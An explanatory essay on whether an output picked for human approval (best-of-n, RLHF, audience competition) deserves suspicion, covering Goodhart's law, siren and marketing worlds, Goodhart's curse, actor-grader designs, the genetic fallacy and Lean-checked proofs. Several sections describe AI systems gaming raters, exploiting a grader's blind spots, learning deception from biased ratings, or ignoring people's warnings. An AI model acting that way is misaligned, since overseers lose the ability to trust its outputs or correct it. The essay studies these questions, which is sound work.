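# Judging an output by how it was selected rather than by what it says

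## What it means for an output to be selected for approval

Selection for approval is any process that keeps a text, plan or answer because people liked it better than the alternatives. Elections and advertising work partly this way, and so does the training of many AI chatbots. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that being selected this way makes an output suspect, while others think a good argument is still good however it was selected.

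Suppose a town council has to decide whether to repair or replace an old bridge. It receives two reports that recommend replacement in exactly the same words. An engineer wrote the first after inspecting the bridge and calculating what each option would cost over thirty years. If the figures had favored repair, the engineer would have recommended it. The second report was one of 1,000 drafts from a language model, some for repair and some for replacement, with a wide range of reasons. A panel of residents scored every draft, and the council received the one they liked best. Should the council treat the two reports differently?

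Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, drew a similar contrast in the 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*. One of two sealed boxes holds a diamond. A clever arguer sells their services to whichever box owner bids more, writes down the conclusion that this owner's box has the diamond, and only then collects the signs that favour it. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and derives the conclusion from them. The two sheets may sound much alike when read aloud, but the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. The essay ends by cautioning against overusing the point, since it is still probably daytime if the cleverest arguer in the world remarks that the sun is shining. The bridge case is also less stark than the diamond, because nobody bribed the panel and residents may well like sound reasoning. If they do, their favourite draft partly reflects the facts about the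 bridge, though it is hard to know how much.

An *output* is anything someone has to judge, such as a text, an argument, a plan or a program. The *evaluator* is the person, group or model whose approval decides which outputs are kept, here the panel. *Approval* is the evaluator's favourable verdict or score, and *quality* is what approval ought to measure, which for the bridge is whether replacement really is the better course. The *pool* is the set of candidates before selection, here the 1,000 drafts. For a machine that could keep writing drafts forever, the pool is a probability distribution. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the process favours high approval, so taking the best of 1,000 applies more of it than taking the better of two. *Provenance* is the whole history of how an output arrived, including what the process selected for and from how many candidates. The engineer's report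 has a provenance too, since the engineer probably discarded a draft or two and may have wanted to please the council.

### Three ways of selecting for approval

The simplest procedure is *best-of-n*. A model generates n candidates for the same request, a scorer grades each one, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. OpenAI used this on WebGPT, an early system that browsed the web to answer questions, and found that picking the best of 64 answers gave better results than a version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

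Best-of-n selects for approval, in the sense meant here, only when its scorer measures human preference. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines the procedure for any scorer, including one that measures correctness in mathematics or code. The evaluator can be a person or a model. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), developers who collect preferences usually sample several responses from one model and have a human annotator, a model trained on ratings or another language model pick the winners and losers.

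*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies this selection to the model that writes the outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, which is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings and stands in for the raters from then on. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

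The reward model commonly rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A wins about 73 per cent of comparisons when it leads by one point and about 88 per cent when it leads by two. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every answer would not change any prediction. The scores rank answers against one another but don't measure whether any of them is good.

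A single comparison also records very little. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct at the time and was also longer and more careful-sounding. The preference label does not show which of these features led to the choice.

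After RLHF, even a single answer that was never compared with alternatives is a product of selection, because many earlier comparisons shaped what the model was likely to write. This selection pressure can also be much stronger than is practical with best-of-n, which generates n candidates and picks the best. In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning could typically move a model a certain distance from its original distribution of outputs before true quality began to fall. OpenAI calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to get equally far.

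The same training method can reward correctness instead. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the solution to a mathematics problem or runs the code, and the score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. Liu and colleagues point out that this works only where such a check exists, and that even there it usually captures a narrow part of quality, leaving out qualities such as helpfulness and tone.

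Competition for an audience is the oldest of the three procedures. Sellers, candidates and influencers put out messages, the public chooses among them, and others imitate the messages that win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reproduces this process in an experiment. A language model receives a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article and writes competing messages about it. Another language model simulates twenty people, each with a persona, who comment on two of the messages and choose one. The experimenters train the first model on the message that the majority prefers and discard the other. In a variant, the model also learns to predict the comments, which gives it information about what the audience liked in a message. Real competitors do something similar when they study their customers, and much of the selection then happens before the public sees any message.

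### Why anyone would look to the process

If the council could look up whether replacement was the right choice, it would have little reason to care who had liked which draft. In research on image classifiers, the right answer is available. In the textbook case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label the animal a gibbon, which is an error because the photograph shows a panda. *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers need to know, uses a ground-truth function that assigns every input its true label, and defines an input as adversarial if someone crafted it to make the model return an incorrect answer.

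That definition already includes a condition on where the input came from. *MagNet* (2017), which proposes a defence for classifiers, makes the condition explicit. Every classifier gets some natural pictures wrong, but these don't count as adversarial, because an attacker must have generated the input artificially to fool the classifier. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) counts an input as adversarial even if the attack fails, since otherwise every classifier would by definition have a 100 per cent error rate on adversarial inputs. So an input's origin matters even in a field with clear labels, though the label is still needed to tell whether an attack has worked.

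*MagNet* takes the true label from prevailing human judgement, while Goodfellow wants an absolute standard of correct behaviour, to which human labellers may be the best available approximation. The difference hardly matters for pictures of pandas, but it does matter when the evaluator is human. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if an adversarial input were defined as one on which the answer departs from human judgement, nobody could ever make one for humans.

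The experimenters altered pictures to mislead ten vision models at once, then showed the pictures to 38 people for roughly 65 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The alterations influenced people's answers. The experimenters counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the picture before the alteration, assuming that a small change could not turn a cat into a dog. The result is about snap perception and leaves open whether a panel with an afternoon to think could be misled in a comparable way. It does show that an error in human judgement is easy to identify when the unaltered original is available.

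A recommendation about a bridge has no clean original to compare it with. Its cost estimates can be checked against actual costs over thirty years, but no fact may ever settle whether a handsomer bridge is worth the extra money, and many other value judgements have no agreed label either. Security researchers met a similar problem when they turned from images to chatbots. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) observes that success is relatively easy to define for an adversarial image, where a small change has to produce a wrong label. An attack meant to make a chatbot write something "harmful" has no such test, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers now commonly ask another language model to judge, but its judgement falls short of a human's and it may itself be open to attack.

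We can sometimes know how an output was selected even when we can't tell whether it is correct. A council may be unable to judge whether a report is right, yet know that it won a contest for the residents' approval. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives one reason this knowledge might be useful. It considers a "helper" model that assists in training or overseeing a main system, and argues that the main system is more likely to exploit the helper's weaknesses when it trains on the helper's verdicts than when it trains toward a goal largely independent of them. The argument concerns machine evaluators with known weaknesses, and applying it to human evaluators requires a further inference.

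### Goodhart's law

This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. The popular version, which OpenAI quotes, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. In the bridge example, the goal is the better course for the town, the measure is the panel's score, and picking the top draft out of 1,000 makes that score the target.

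*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can break its link to the goal. The *regressional* variant arises because measures are inexact. If a score is merit plus luck, picking the highest score selects for both. An employer who hires the top performer among fifty interviewees will usually get someone good, though not quite as good as they seemed in the interview. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since in their simple model selecting for higher scores still gives higher expected merit, though less than the scores indicate.

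In the *extremal* variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limits, so its readings lose their usual relation to damage in the worst storms.

The *causal* variant requires someone to intervene. High marks normally go with learning, but a teacher who changes the marks in the register raises the measure without improving learning. In the *adversarial* variant, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras for the reward and left more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant present this as supposed history, but it still illustrates the mechanism.

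The first two variants require only selection, so they can affect the 1,000 drafts even though no one in that example meddles or schemes. If a firm that earns its fees from new bridges had written the drafts to suit the panel's tastes, the adversarial variant would apply too. Selecting on a measure doesn't always backfire. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes formal work that separates cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from cases where it does harm, and the strength of the selection is one factor that can determine which happens.

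### The process view and the content view

According to the *process view*, selection for approval makes an output suspect regardless of what it contains. On this view, the council should be warier of the second bridge report than of the first, even though the words are the same.

According to the *content view*, the council should judge an output only by what it contains. Someone who holds this view would give the two bridge reports the same verdict, because both reports contain the same claims and reasons.

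## The case for suspecting whatever was selected to win approval

The council's two bridge reports contain the same words, so anyone who distrusts only the second needs a reason from outside the text. The fullest attempts to give one come from people who write about advanced AI. They have in mind much larger searches than a panel's choice among 1,000 drafts, and outputs that are much harder for evaluators to check than a bridge report.

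### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) begins with a thought experiment. A superintelligent AI is secretly evil, but its makers have restricted it to designing possible future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. People inspect the designs, and if they approve of one, its plan goes ahead and works perfectly. The AI has to carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

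Such an AI would design what Armstrong calls a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but conceals terrible suffering. He imagines one that at first looks complicated and rather frightening, with a hint of something more. The longer he studies it, the more it seems to confirm his half-formed ideas about what makes a life worthwhile, and he takes every doubt as another sign that the AI understands him. The AI has hidden the suffering at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. People inspect a world using their values, some yardsticks and perhaps some clever ways of finding out what is really going on, which Armstrong collectively calls their inspection criteria. A whole future universe is far more complicated than anyone's criteria, which leaves plenty of room for horrors they would miss.

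He then removes the AI from the scenario. If an evil AI could design a siren world, that world was already possible, and a search through all possible worlds would find it even if nobody meant harm. The same search would also find many worlds that are both seductive and very good. These may well outnumber the siren worlds, since a siren world must contain both horrors and the machinery to hide them.

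Armstrong calls the second danger *marketing worlds*. They hide no deliberate evil, and they score highest because everything in them is devoted to impressing the inspector. A really good world is unlikely to be one of them, because happy people don't spend their days displaying their happiness to a possible observer. Armstrong compares two superintelligences that compete for an outside observer's score. One has a population of independent, happy people whom it doesn't compel to do anything. The other has puppets that can appear to feel whatever it likes. If both know in advance how they will be scored, the second has far more freedom to score well.

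Adding more checks makes the set of criteria longer, but the search still selects for passing all of it. Armstrong considers a search that starts with a summary of each world, continues with a deeper automated check and ends with a brief look by a person. He expects the winners to be worlds that pass the first two stages and win the person over.

How far this defeats the checks depends on how many candidates the search covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent checks each let through one misleading candidate in 100, so that one in a million gets past all three. A search that covered a billion misleading candidates would turn up about 1,000 that passed. With 1,000 drafts about a bridge, the same checks would almost certainly let none through, even if every draft were misleading. Armstrong's point is a good one about searches through possible universes, but a town council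 could still gain a lot from an extra check.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose proposal had partly inspired the post, doubted that anyone needed to run such a search. He didn't see why the process that looks for candidates should be more powerful than the process that evaluates them. Another commenter thought the whole problem was overfitting, which means fitting a statistical model to noise in its data. Armstrong disagreed, replying that the search may fit its target extremely well, but that the target is our approval of the choice rather than a good choice.

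### Are the highest-scoring worlds worse than the rest?

Armstrong advised searching less thoroughly, for instance by accepting a random world from among those that people would judge good enough. One commenter wasn't persuaded. Stricter criteria leave fewer worlds, but the commenter saw no reason why a larger share of them should be bad. Looking at fewer worlds wouldn't change the share of sirens either.

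Armstrong answered that the problem was the size of the search, not the share. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10^102 worlds would contain about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly no sirens. A sample of 10^125 would contain about 10^25 acceptable worlds and 100,000 siren or marketing worlds. Acceptable worlds are the overwhelming majority in both samples, but the procedure picks the highest-ranked world, and Armstrong assumes that any siren or marketing world in the sample will outrank every acceptable one.

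The commenter found the argument clearer after this but still wanted a reason to think that a top score goes with low quality. Approval and quality may peak in different places, but quality needn't be low where approval is highest. If approval is our best estimate of quality, the highest-scoring world is still the best bet. Even if approval and quality were unrelated among acceptable worlds, choosing by approval would do no harm on average.

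Armstrong replied that appeal and goodness compete for resources. If we want apples but select for bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another participant suggested that appeal and goodness rise together at first, but that once every candidate looks excellent, real improvements become hard to find, while exploiting a human bias remains about as easy as before.

So the marketing-world argument must also assume that making an output look better uses up something needed to make it better. This is plausible for a two-page bridge report, where a paragraph that reassures residents takes the place of one on maintenance costs. It is less plausible when readers like what makes a report good, such as clear figures and an honest account of the risks.

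### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky reaches a similar worry without assuming deceivers or hidden horrors. He coined the name "Goodhart's curse" by joining Goodhart's law to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to have an estimate that is too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, uses V for what we truly value and U for our measure of it. A powerful agent that makes U as high as it can will tend to find the places where U exceeds V. The agent needn't want to cheat, because errors in its favour are most likely where U is very high.

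The simplest form of the curse is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which an item's score U is the sum of its true value V and a measurement error D. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, V and D are independent and follow bell curves around zero, with variances of 1 and 10. An item with a U of 11 then has, on average, a V of 1 and a D of 10. Most of its apparent merit is error, though it is still better than the average item, whose V is zero.

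The problem is worse when the measure is much less reliable in some parts of the pool than in others, because the highest scores then come disproportionately from the unreliable parts. A wider search is more likely to include such a part. Yudkowsky gives the example of an early search engine that looks for omelette recipes by counting how often a page contains the word "omelet". This works well at first because nobody has a reason to write the pages that would score highest, which would just repeat the word. Once people rely on the search engine, spammers do have a reason, and they put "omelet omelet omelet" on pages that sell Viagra, so the pool now includes pages that exploit the count.

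Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. Scott Garrabrant gave a case where it does little harm. If score and quality follow a joint bell curve and tend to rise together, picking the highest score is still the best way to get high quality.

Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but producing as many smiles as possible could mean filling the world with molecule-sized smiley faces and no happiness at all. Arbital treats this asymmetry as a hint about the conditions under which Goodhart's curse applies, which are not yet known. Until someone finds them, the curse is a warning about what strong selection can do, and whether it applies to a particular evaluator has to be checked case by case.

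### An AI whose sentences people rate

Yudkowsky applies the curse to human approval. He imagines an AI that outputs English sentences, each of which a person rates from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. To isolate the effect of the ratings from other dangers, he assumes that the AI tries only to get a high rating for its present sentence, makes no long-term plans, and isn't clever enough to seize the rating button in a single round.

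He expects it to fail anyway, because people can tell good arguments from bad ones only if the search for persuasive arguments isn't too intense. On his account, which he calls oversimplified, human judgement evolved in an arms race with human persuaders. Some people gained by talking others into things, and listeners gained by noticing bad arguments. The result was a rough balance, suited to the persuasive effort people could muster at the time. An AI that searches much harder for highly rated sentences would put more pressure on our judgement than it evolved to withstand.

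The AI is useful only if its sentences get higher ratings than a person's would. Yudkowsky argues that these higher ratings are also a reason to worry, because they imply that the AI is searching harder against the rater than a person does. He thinks we can predict that the rater's judgement will eventually fail without knowing how it will fail. A parallel from computer security is the Rowhammer attack, which changes a protected part of a computer's memory by repeatedly writing to a part next to it. Someone who didn't know the trick could read the attacker's code and see no reason why it should work.

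People who discussed the example with him mostly accepted the danger but disputed how soon it would arrive. One hoped that debate between AIs would let people reliably judge more complex arguments, and so delay the failure. Another said that if the AI could output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and people rated each step separately, it would have little to exploit. Someone also suggested that AIs working at about human level would be useful enough, and wouldn't need to search hard enough to defeat anyone's judgement. Another reply was that human-level work with the right aims might be harder to achieve than the highest possible rating.

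The evolutionary story makes it likely that there is a breaking point, but we can't tell from it whether the best of 1,000 drafts is anywhere near that point. A persuasive human writer may well discard dozens of versions, and people have long lived with such writers.

The dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Yudkowsky's related claim that human raters make systematic errors, and that a system which learns to satisfy them perfectly will learn those errors too. One participant describes how raters could gradually turn accidental misrepresentation into skilled deception by punishing the misleading answers they catch and rewarding the ones they miss. This participant doubts that the outcome must be disastrous, since training on ratings also rewards answers that really are good.

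The other participant thinks that small errors in the ratings would be harmless if they stayed small everywhere, and that problems arise where ratings are wildly wrong. For instance, visitors to a theme park may spend 95 per cent of their time in queues, but the queues make up only about 30 per cent of what they remember, so a rating given afterwards would mostly reflect the rides. The first participant gives a less dramatic example: at 20 they decided to maximise the number of pages they read per day, and soon found themselves choosing lighter books.

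### An agent that aims at the verdict

Armstrong's search and Yudkowsky's curse don't require anyone to look for the evaluator's mistakes, but Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, considers agents that would look for them on purpose. In two 2022 essays, one written with Garrett Baker, he examines a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the builders want diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the builders succeed in making the actor care only about getting a high grade.

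Turner argues that this actor doesn't care about diamonds at all. Producing lots of them is one way to get a high grade and misleading the grader is another, so the actor will search for inputs that fool the grader. Turner expects a sufficiently clever actor with a large space of real-world plans to exploit the grader even when the goal is as simple as petting dogs, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses.

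He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, she makes him care about those things; in the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. At first the two boys act alike. As the second boy grows cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans higher if they involve being near that teacher, so he begins to work a little less and spend a little more time around the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find a sequence of scribbles with a predicted score from her of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy can also make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to look for them.

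This argument covers only agents whose goal is the grade, and Turner says explicitly that training a model with grades need not produce such an agent. Rewards shape a model's habits, and a model that people rewarded for good work may simply have learned to do good work. His argument therefore applies to a chatbot after RLHF only if the training left it aiming at approval, and to the 1,000 bridge drafts only if the language model was trying to please the panel when it wrote them.

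Turner doubted that better graders would solve the problem. He was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar ability, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter. These figures are his judgement, not experimental results. He would rather give the AI the right values directly, as the mother does with the first boy. A follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, argues that such values don't have to withstand attack, because they guide the search and are not its target. An agent that values learning will avoid anything that would falsely satisfy that value, because it would learn less.

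Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how the mother gave the boy the right values. She might have ended up with a son who loves difficult work for its own sake and signs up for ever harder courses while his marks fall. A developer who wanted an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, and get an AI that values pictures. In Shah's view, the underlying danger is strong selection for something slightly different from what we want. It matters little whether the error is in a grader or in the AI's own values.

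Charles Foster, defending Turner's position, answered that any design can end up with the wrong goal, but that a design with an actor and a grader has a further problem because the actor has a reason to exploit the grader. An AI with slightly wrong values has no particular motive to make them worse. Shah replied that the size of the errors matters more than how many kinds there are, and that an imperfect grader might still be good enough that the actor couldn't exploit it. He thought it was unclear which design was better.

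Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that people consider only a few plans at a time and still fall for scams, cults and wild ideologies, some of which they invent themselves while honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner agreed that this happens but noted that most of these cases involve someone trying to win the victims over.

Shah's objection gives grounds for suspecting more than the process view does. If strong selection for any imperfect stand-in leads to trouble, then the problem applies to the engineer's own sense of what makes a good report as well as to approval. Turner's argument gives a reason to single out approval, because an agent that aims at approval gains from the evaluator's mistakes, while an engineer who wants a safe bridge does not.

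### The argument the three share

Armstrong, Yudkowsky and Turner give reasons that together form a general argument about outputs, though none of them lays out such an argument or was writing about bridge reports.

1. An evaluator can apply only a limited set of tests, so a large enough pool contains some poor outputs that would win strong approval. All three accept this.
2. The outputs that win the most approval tend to have more of it than their quality warrants, and a harder search tends to widen the gap. This is Yudkowsky's Goodhart's curse.
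3. The process that selected the output searched hard enough to reach misleading ones. Turner supports this for agents that aim at the verdict, because they have a reason to look for such outputs.
4. Inspecting the output further doesn't restore trust, because the process selected it for passing inspection. Armstrong supports this with his argument about added stages.
5. The evaluator therefore has reason to distrust the output, whatever it contains.

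The third premise is the hardest to apply to everyday cases. It holds for a superintelligent actor and may hold for Yudkowsky's sentence-writer, but it could easily fail for a panel with 1,000 drafts.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on when the further inspection happens. Suppose the panel picks its favourite draft and the council then asks an engineer to check only that draft. Nobody selected the draft to satisfy the engineer, so the check can still reveal a lot. If the council instead goes down the panel's list until the engineer accepts a draft, the engineer's approval becomes part of the selection, and Armstrong's argument starts to apply again. The effect would be small if the engineer rejected only a few drafts.

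### How much distrust follows

The fifth step doesn't specify how much distrust is warranted. It could mean that every output selected for approval is bad, that every such output deserves less trust than its appeal suggests, or that the evaluator's approval is no longer evidence.

The premises don't show that every such output is bad. Armstrong writes that a marketing world may well be terrible, which allows for exceptions, and in Yudkowsky's bell-curve example the item with a U of 11 is still better than average. The bridge reports recommend the same thing for the same reasons, so if the engineer's recommendation is right, the panel's favourite is right too.

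Trusting an output less than its appeal suggests is much easier to justify. The second premise is nearly enough on its own, and the conclusion holds even in Garrabrant's mild case, where the top choice is very good but not as good as it looks. Someone who accepts this conclusion can still choose the output that people like best.

Approval loses all value as evidence only if good and bad outputs from the process are equally likely to win it. Suppose a machine could write a report that delighted the panel whether it recommended repair or replacement, and someone had chosen the recommendation in advance. The council could then learn nothing about the bridge from the panel's delight. This is a serious possibility for the very powerful searches that Armstrong and Yudkowsky describe. Even so, it would not show that the recommendation was wrong, and the council would know only as much as it did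 before it heard the panel's opinion.

Armstrong later took a more hopeful view. *All I know is Goodhart* refers to his earlier argument that we can use knowledge of our own uncertainty to reduce Goodhart's effect or even remove it. For example, someone who knows roughly how far scores overstate quality can mark them down. Arbital is more pessimistic about building such caution into a powerful AI, because a wide enough search will also find the flaws in the correction. An AI that is unsure what people value has a reason to heed their warnings, but it may lose that reason as it learns more if its makers have defined human values badly. It may scan a human brain, conclude with confidence that people want heroin above all else, and ignore them when they tell it to stop.

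## The case for judging only what the output contains

People who would treat the two bridge reports alike can accept that strong selection for approval turns up bad outputs. They argue that the council only has to judge the report in front of it, not the whole pool, and that an engineer's good intentions don't correct wrong figures. If the inspection results are correct and the costs add up, replacement is the better course, regardless of who wrote the report or how many other drafts were rejected.

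### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks use the term *genetic fallacy* for judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a senator who got an idea from a dream. A listener who concludes that the senator's reasons must be flawed commits the fallacy, because the dream explains only how the senator came by the idea. *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward, 2010) links the usual account of the fallacy to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, which covers how people arrive at a belief, and the context of justification, which covers what supports it. On this account, the fallacy consists in confusing the two.

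*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives an example close to selection for approval. A politician takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters wouldn't elect anyone who opposed that position. The philosopher Klement thinks it would be a fallacy to infer from this that the position is wrong. It would equally be a fallacy to infer that the position was right if taking it had lost the politician campaign money, though we might admire the courage.

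Klement accepts some reasoning from origins. If someone with good eyesight looks at a mat in daylight from a few feet away and comes to believe a cat is on it, the belief is very probably true, and we can say so without looking at the mat ourselves. In general, a belief deserves credit if it came from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.

Arguing from a belief's origin to its falsity is harder. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers. This is a terrible way to form beliefs, but the toy is right about half the time, so learning that a belief came from it is no evidence that the belief is false. The origin would be evidence of falsity only if the process were wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such processes are rare, though teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents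 believe may be an example.

If Klement is right, a council can't reject a recommendation just because residents liked the report. It would need a reason to think their approval is a sign of bad advice. Armstrong gives such a reason for marketing worlds, which are made appealing with resources that could have made them better. In ordinary cases, the council is more likely to find that approval is only a weak guide to whether the advice is good.

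Klement does allow one negative use of origins. People sometimes argue that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why so many people hold it. A critic can fairly reply with a better explanation, such as wishful thinking or pressure to conform. This undermines that argument for the belief but doesn't show that the belief is false. Some critics of moral beliefs argue similarly when they trace those beliefs to evolution. If a councillor claimed that the panel's favourite out of 1,000 drafts must be the soundest, a colleague could fairly answer that residents liked its reassuring tone, though this wouldn't weaken the draft's own arguments.

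A report also contains claims that its readers have to take on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony, where the source matters, from argument, where it doesn't. We should give a liar's word little credit, but a liar can still produce a valid argument. Suppose the bridge report states that two of the piers have corroded. It matters a great deal whether an engineer inspected them or a language model merely wrote the sentence. But anyone who can do the sums can check the calculation that leads from corroded piers to a thirty-year cost. The content view is therefore most plausible for an output's reasoning. To apply it to the claim about the piers, the council would have to send someone to look at them, and would then no longer depend on the author's word.

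### How an argument can make authority irrelevant

Yudkowsky supplied much of the case for suspicion, but he also wrote one of the clearest defences of judging by content, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, which appears on the website Read the Sequences. In its opening example, Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a 14-year-old delinquent, each make a surprising claim about rocks. Arthur, a listener, gives Barry's claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and Charles's 10 per cent, which is sensible while he has only their word. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. As long as Arthur can follow the arguments, Barry's fame now counts for very little.

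In another case, Arthur hears the arguments before he learns about the speakers. David explains a claim about physics in detail, while Ernie's explanation of a different claim relies on leaps of faith, and each insists that it is the best explanation anyone could get from him. When Arthur then learns that they have the same credentials, David's claim is still far more plausible. A listener who knows only a speaker's authority has good reason to ask for the argument, and once he fully understands it, he can learn little more from the authority.

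Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it is running there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they know it is night. The night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the sprinkler *screens off* the night, meaning that anyone who knows whether the sprinkler is running can ignore the time.

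Arguments can screen off authority in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have come across those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and a reader who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

For outputs in general, the corresponding condition is

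P(quality | content, provenance) = P(quality | content).

The left side is the probability that an output is good given both its content and its provenance, and the right side is the probability given its content alone. Where the two are equal, the council loses nothing by ignoring the panel.

Provenance can still be useful to someone who hasn't examined the content. Suppose engineers' recommendations turn out right 90 per cent of the time and residents' favourites 60 per cent. A councillor who hasn't read either report should trust the engineer's more. Another councillor has had the piers inspected, looked up the prices and redone the calculation, and is now 97 per cent sure that replacement is better. If the condition holds, that councillor should be 97 per cent sure whether the report is the engineer's recommendation or the residents' favourite.

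Yudkowsky admits that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and a listener can't get that knowledge from the argument alone. Judging a single step may also take intuitions that come only with decades of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about Bayesian probability from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than to the same statement from himself. A good argument can outweigh that small difference. When Yudkowsky found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra settled who was right.

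### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting the condition, especially when a computer has checked them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October 2026, announced that the company's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This 1999 conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of constraints, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis is that every method needs about 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero.

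The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Leaving constants and smaller factors aside, the new algorithm takes

2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. As n grows, this exponent eventually drops below cn for every fixed c, however small, so the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language for writing theorems and their proofs as computer code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it, even if it were the one success among a billion failed attempts. An invalid step would still be invalid even if every reader found it convincing. Langley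 (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that, at least in theory, once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

People still have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the one they meant. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the blog Xena, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem, but they might miss one that made a theorem easier to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", and that proving that statement would not prove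 the real hypothesis.

Earlier in October, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers contains a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who heard that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code states its main result, but anyone who compared the two could see that it doesn't. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider made this comparison for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider didn't judge the proof itself, but found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound.

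The comparison can be a huge job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it.

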